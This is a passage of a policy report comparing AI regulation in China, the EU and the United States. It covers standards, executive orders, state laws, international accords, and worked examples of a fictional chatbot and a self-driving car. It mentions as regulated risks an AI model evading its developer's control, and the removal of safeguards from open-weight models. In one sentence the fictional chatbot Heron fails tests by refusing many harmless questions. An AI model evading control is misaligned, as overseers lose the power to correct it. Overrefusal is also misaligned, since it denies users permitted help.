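The delay was partly because the technical standards were late. A company that follows an official European standard can presume it complies with the matching part of the act. European Parliament Research reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and that by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. The Commission had not yet asked for any standards on general-purpose models and relied on a code of practice.

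China has detailed standards but no general AI law, the opposite of the EU's problem. The standards committee TC260 can move quickly partly because it sits under the CAC, the regulator that uses its work. European standards bodies are independent of the Commission and must reconcile the views of many countries. Companies in China get precise pass marks sooner, but the regulator has much more influence over what the tests measure.

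Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the act demands too much of high-risk systems, argued in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the amendments were more cosmetic than real and only gave the EU more time. The postponed rules keep the same duties on risk management, data and human oversight, so a company that finds them too burdensome now will still face them in December 2027.

### Voluntary federal tests and binding state laws

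The main federal arrangement for testing new models in the United States is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of cyber abilities to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners. The order does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval.

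Developers can refuse to take part in the White House framework for testing AI models. The Congressional Research Service identified this as a possible gap, and also noted that the definition of covered models might be too narrow and the review too short. Outsiders cannot easily judge how serious these gaps are. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the government had finalised the details in August without publishing them.

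The voluntary system may be less voluntary in practice than it sounds. Conner (2026) described it as "de facto" licensing in *The Many Open Questions*, though he noted that outsiders could not tell which models it covered. The Congressional Research Service also reports that the administration required Anthropic, an American developer, to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities. China's filing system for chatbots has likewise become stricter in practice. The two governments use this leverage for different purposes, as the American tests concern cyberattacks while the Chinese tests put most weight on politically sensitive answers and discrimination.

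On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed a further voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Trump also ordered the replacement of the term "Artificial Intelligence" that day (The White House, 2026, *Fact Sheet*), but the new name adds no duties for developers.

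US states have gone further. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and places its strictest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework, report on their risk assessments when they release a model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million for each violation.

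California's law explicitly includes loss of control in its definition of catastrophic risk, covering a model that evades the control of its developer or user and contributes to mass casualties or at least $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. China's 2023 measures do not cover internal use. But California relies on developers' own assessments, and models do not need the state's approval.

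New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025, the same month Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so companies still have to comply unless a court or Congress intervenes.

### A chatbot in three markets

Suppose the company that owns Heron, the fictional chatbot, wants to launch it in China, the EU and California. The company trained the model itself, using 2 × 10^25 operations.

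| | China | EU | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Safety tests, security assessment and filing | Technical documents, copyright policy, summary of training data and risk evaluation | No duties under the frontier law, since the model is too small |
| Whose consent the owner needs | The CAC's acceptance | Nobody's | Nobody's |
| What users must learn | That content is AI-generated | That they are talking to AI, unless this is obvious | Depends on the service |
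| After launch | Monitor users and repeat assessments | Keep managing risks and report serious incidents | General consumer and product liability law |

The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations may pose "systemic" risks. Heron was trained with twice that number, so its developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model against deliberate attacks and reduce the risks it finds. The code of practice lists four kinds of risk to examine, including loss of control and help with cyberattacks. The developer does not need permission to release the model, but the Commission can later restrict or withdraw it.

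Heron would need five times as much training to reach the Californian threshold. The NSA's test does not depend on size, so Heron could count as a covered frontier model if it were unusually good at finding flaws in software. Its owner could still decline to give the government early access.

Heron first failed its Chinese tests because it refused too many harmless political questions, a fault that would not block its launch in Europe or California. The European evaluators would care more about a hidden ability to attack a water company's computers, which the Chinese launch standard does not require anyone to measure.

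If the owner turned Heron into a virtual friend, California would require more. The state's companion chatbot law, also in force since January 2026, requires a plan for users who mention suicide and a reminder at least every three hours for users the company knows are minors. The Chinese companion measures require a reminder after two hours for all users and ban virtual partners for minors.

### A Level 3 car in three markets

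A Level 3 car needs more approval than a chatbot in most places. In China, MIIT has to approve the car model, and the first permits restrict self-driving to named roads at up to 50 or 80 km/h. In the EU, a national authority tests and approves the type of vehicle under a United Nations regulation, which has allowed speeds of up to 130 km/h on motorways since January 2023. Drivers may stop watching the road only in countries whose traffic law also allows it, as Germany's has since 2017.

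The AI Act currently adds few requirements for the carmaker. Lawmakers left most rules for AI in cars to vehicle legislation, so the act's requirements that regulated products must meet by 2028 will mostly not apply directly to the car.

The UN regulation specifies how long a system must give the driver to take over, which China's draft traffic law leaves open. After asking the driver to take over, the system must normally keep driving for at least ten seconds before it begins to stop the car by itself. If the fictional driver Gao had been in a car approved under this rule, a court could judge a two-second warning against that requirement. China's mandatory technical standard for Levels 3 and 4 may provide a benchmark from July 2027.

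American carmakers must certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards on matters such as brakes and airbags, but they do not need federal approval for the automated driving system before selling the car. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required crash reports since 2021 and can order a recall. States decide whether a car may drive itself on their roads. Mercedes-Benz obtained a California permit for its Level 3 system in 2023, for certain highways in daylight at up to 40 mph (64 km/h).

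The American system lets a carmaker sell its car sooner, but regulators may discover a fault only after a crash. Chinese and European regulators can catch some faults earlier if their tests resemble real roads. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 sets up an approval process and makes a company responsible for how its approved system drives. The person in the driver's seat cannot be prosecuted for the system's mistakes. The government planned to bring the full framework into force in 2027.

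### Comparative studies and what they miss

Gleb Papyshev and Masaru Yarime (2023), in *The state's role in governing artificial intelligence*, compared 31 national strategies. They read and coded the texts by hand, then used software that groups words into topics. They identified 13 functions of the state, such as research, regulation and national security, and sorted them under the themes of development, control and promotion. Every strategy contained all three, but in different proportions. East Asian and post-Soviet countries emphasised state-led development, EU countries emphasised control, and Britain, Ireland and the United States emphasised promotion of the private sector.

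This fits the 2017 plan's emphasis on research and industry. However, topic software depends on the wording of the text, so a translator who renders *anquan* as "security" in one passage and "safety" in another changes the data even though the policy is the same. "Control" is also Papyshev and Yarime's label for regulation and ethics, so a high score does not mean that a government worries about runaway AI.

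*Talking AI into Being* (Bareis and Katzenbach, 2022) compares the stories told in AI policy documents from China, France, Germany and the United States, and finds them strikingly similar. Each government presented AI as inevitable and hugely disruptive, appealed to national history and foreign competition, and concluded that it had to take the lead, although the futures they imagined were very different. This similarity suggests that the 2017 plan's stress on winning a race was ordinary for the time, not peculiar to China.

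*Governing artificial intelligence in China and the European Union* (Huw Roberts, Josh Cowls and colleagues, 2023) compared the two governments' aims and whom each wanted to benefit. It found that China put innovation first, with a newer concern for "common prosperity", while the EU concentrated on protecting fundamental rights. The study covered only two governments, but this let the researchers read policies in context. The EU has since delayed its rules for high-risk AI, citing simplification, which has narrowed the contrast somewhat.

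The main objection to all this work is that texts do not show what governments do. Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho (2022) tested this for the United States in *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy*. They listed the duties that two executive orders and a law had given federal agencies, then searched for public evidence that the agencies had carried them out. They could verify fewer than 40 per cent. Of the agencies they examined, 88 per cent had not published a required plan identifying their powers over AI. Some agencies may have acted without publishing anything, so the share of duties carried out could be higher.

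The same check would be harder for the 2017 Chinese plan because the State Council didn't assign several of its safety measures to a ministry. But the American result suggests that poor implementation is not just a Chinese problem. Comparing only the texts of the rules would also be misleading for each of the three largest markets. China's filing rules are stricter for chatbots in practice than they look on paper, and American testing may be less voluntary than it looks. The European rules on high-risk systems look strict but do not yet apply.

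### Rival international commitments

China has promoted its own approach abroad since October 2023, when Xi launched the non-binding Global AI Governance Initiative. The initiative calls for human control and for tests matched to a system's level of risk. It also opposes exclusive groups of countries and the use of technological monopolies to disrupt AI supply chains. Premier Li Qiang presented the Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai in July 2025. The plan is also non-binding, and its 13 points cover subjects such as infrastructure, data, energy use, safety and help for developing countries.

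Li also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (相, 2026). The organization will be an independent intergovernmental body in Shanghai that aims to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair".

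Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reported that the NPC Standing Committee ratified the agreement on 6 November. Three days later, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China was the first country to ratify it and that the organisation had 38 founding members, Yicai reported. He described its focus as practical cooperation and building skills and capacity in the Global South.

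A commentary in Economic Daily, a state newspaper, justified the organisation by arguing that AI governance is fragmented and that developing countries have too little say. The second complaint is fair, since most countries with powerful AI companies are rich. But another international body could worsen the fragmentation unless it works with existing ones. It is unclear from the organisation's published aims whether it will test models or mainly share technology, though China's emphasis on capacity suggests it will mainly share technology.

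The Paris Call, signed on 9 November 2026, is more specific about dangerous models (full text in Government of the Netherlands, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). Governments and companies commit to a common framework for evaluating advanced models, including for loss of control. Developers also promise to have mechanisms for shutting down models they control, even during training and internal use. The signatories acknowledge that people can remove the safeguards from open-weight models, a problem TC260 also identified in 2026.

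The Dutch government lists nine countries as signatories of the Paris Call, including Britain, Canada, France and Japan. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) names only six, omitting Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. China, the United States, Google and Meta did not sign. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the text was too weak, and Stanciuc pointed out that it sets no shared limits on risk. Outside evaluation applies only "where appropriate", which gives companies wide discretion.

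China has signed other such statements, including the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in Britain in November 2023. At an earlier Paris summit, in February 2025, it signed a statement on inclusive AI that Britain and the United States refused to sign. It is unclear why China was absent in November 2026. The promise of shutdown mechanisms fits Xi's call to keep AI under human control, but independent evaluators and protected whistleblowers would be harder to reconcile with the way China supervises its companies.

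Other governments have made similar appeals. On 21 September 2026, leaders from more than twenty countries called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced systems, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. France did not sign, but it hosted the Paris Call seven weeks later, so a missing signature is weak evidence of a country's policy. A stronger test of a signatory would be whether it gives a regulator the power to inspect a model during training and stop it.
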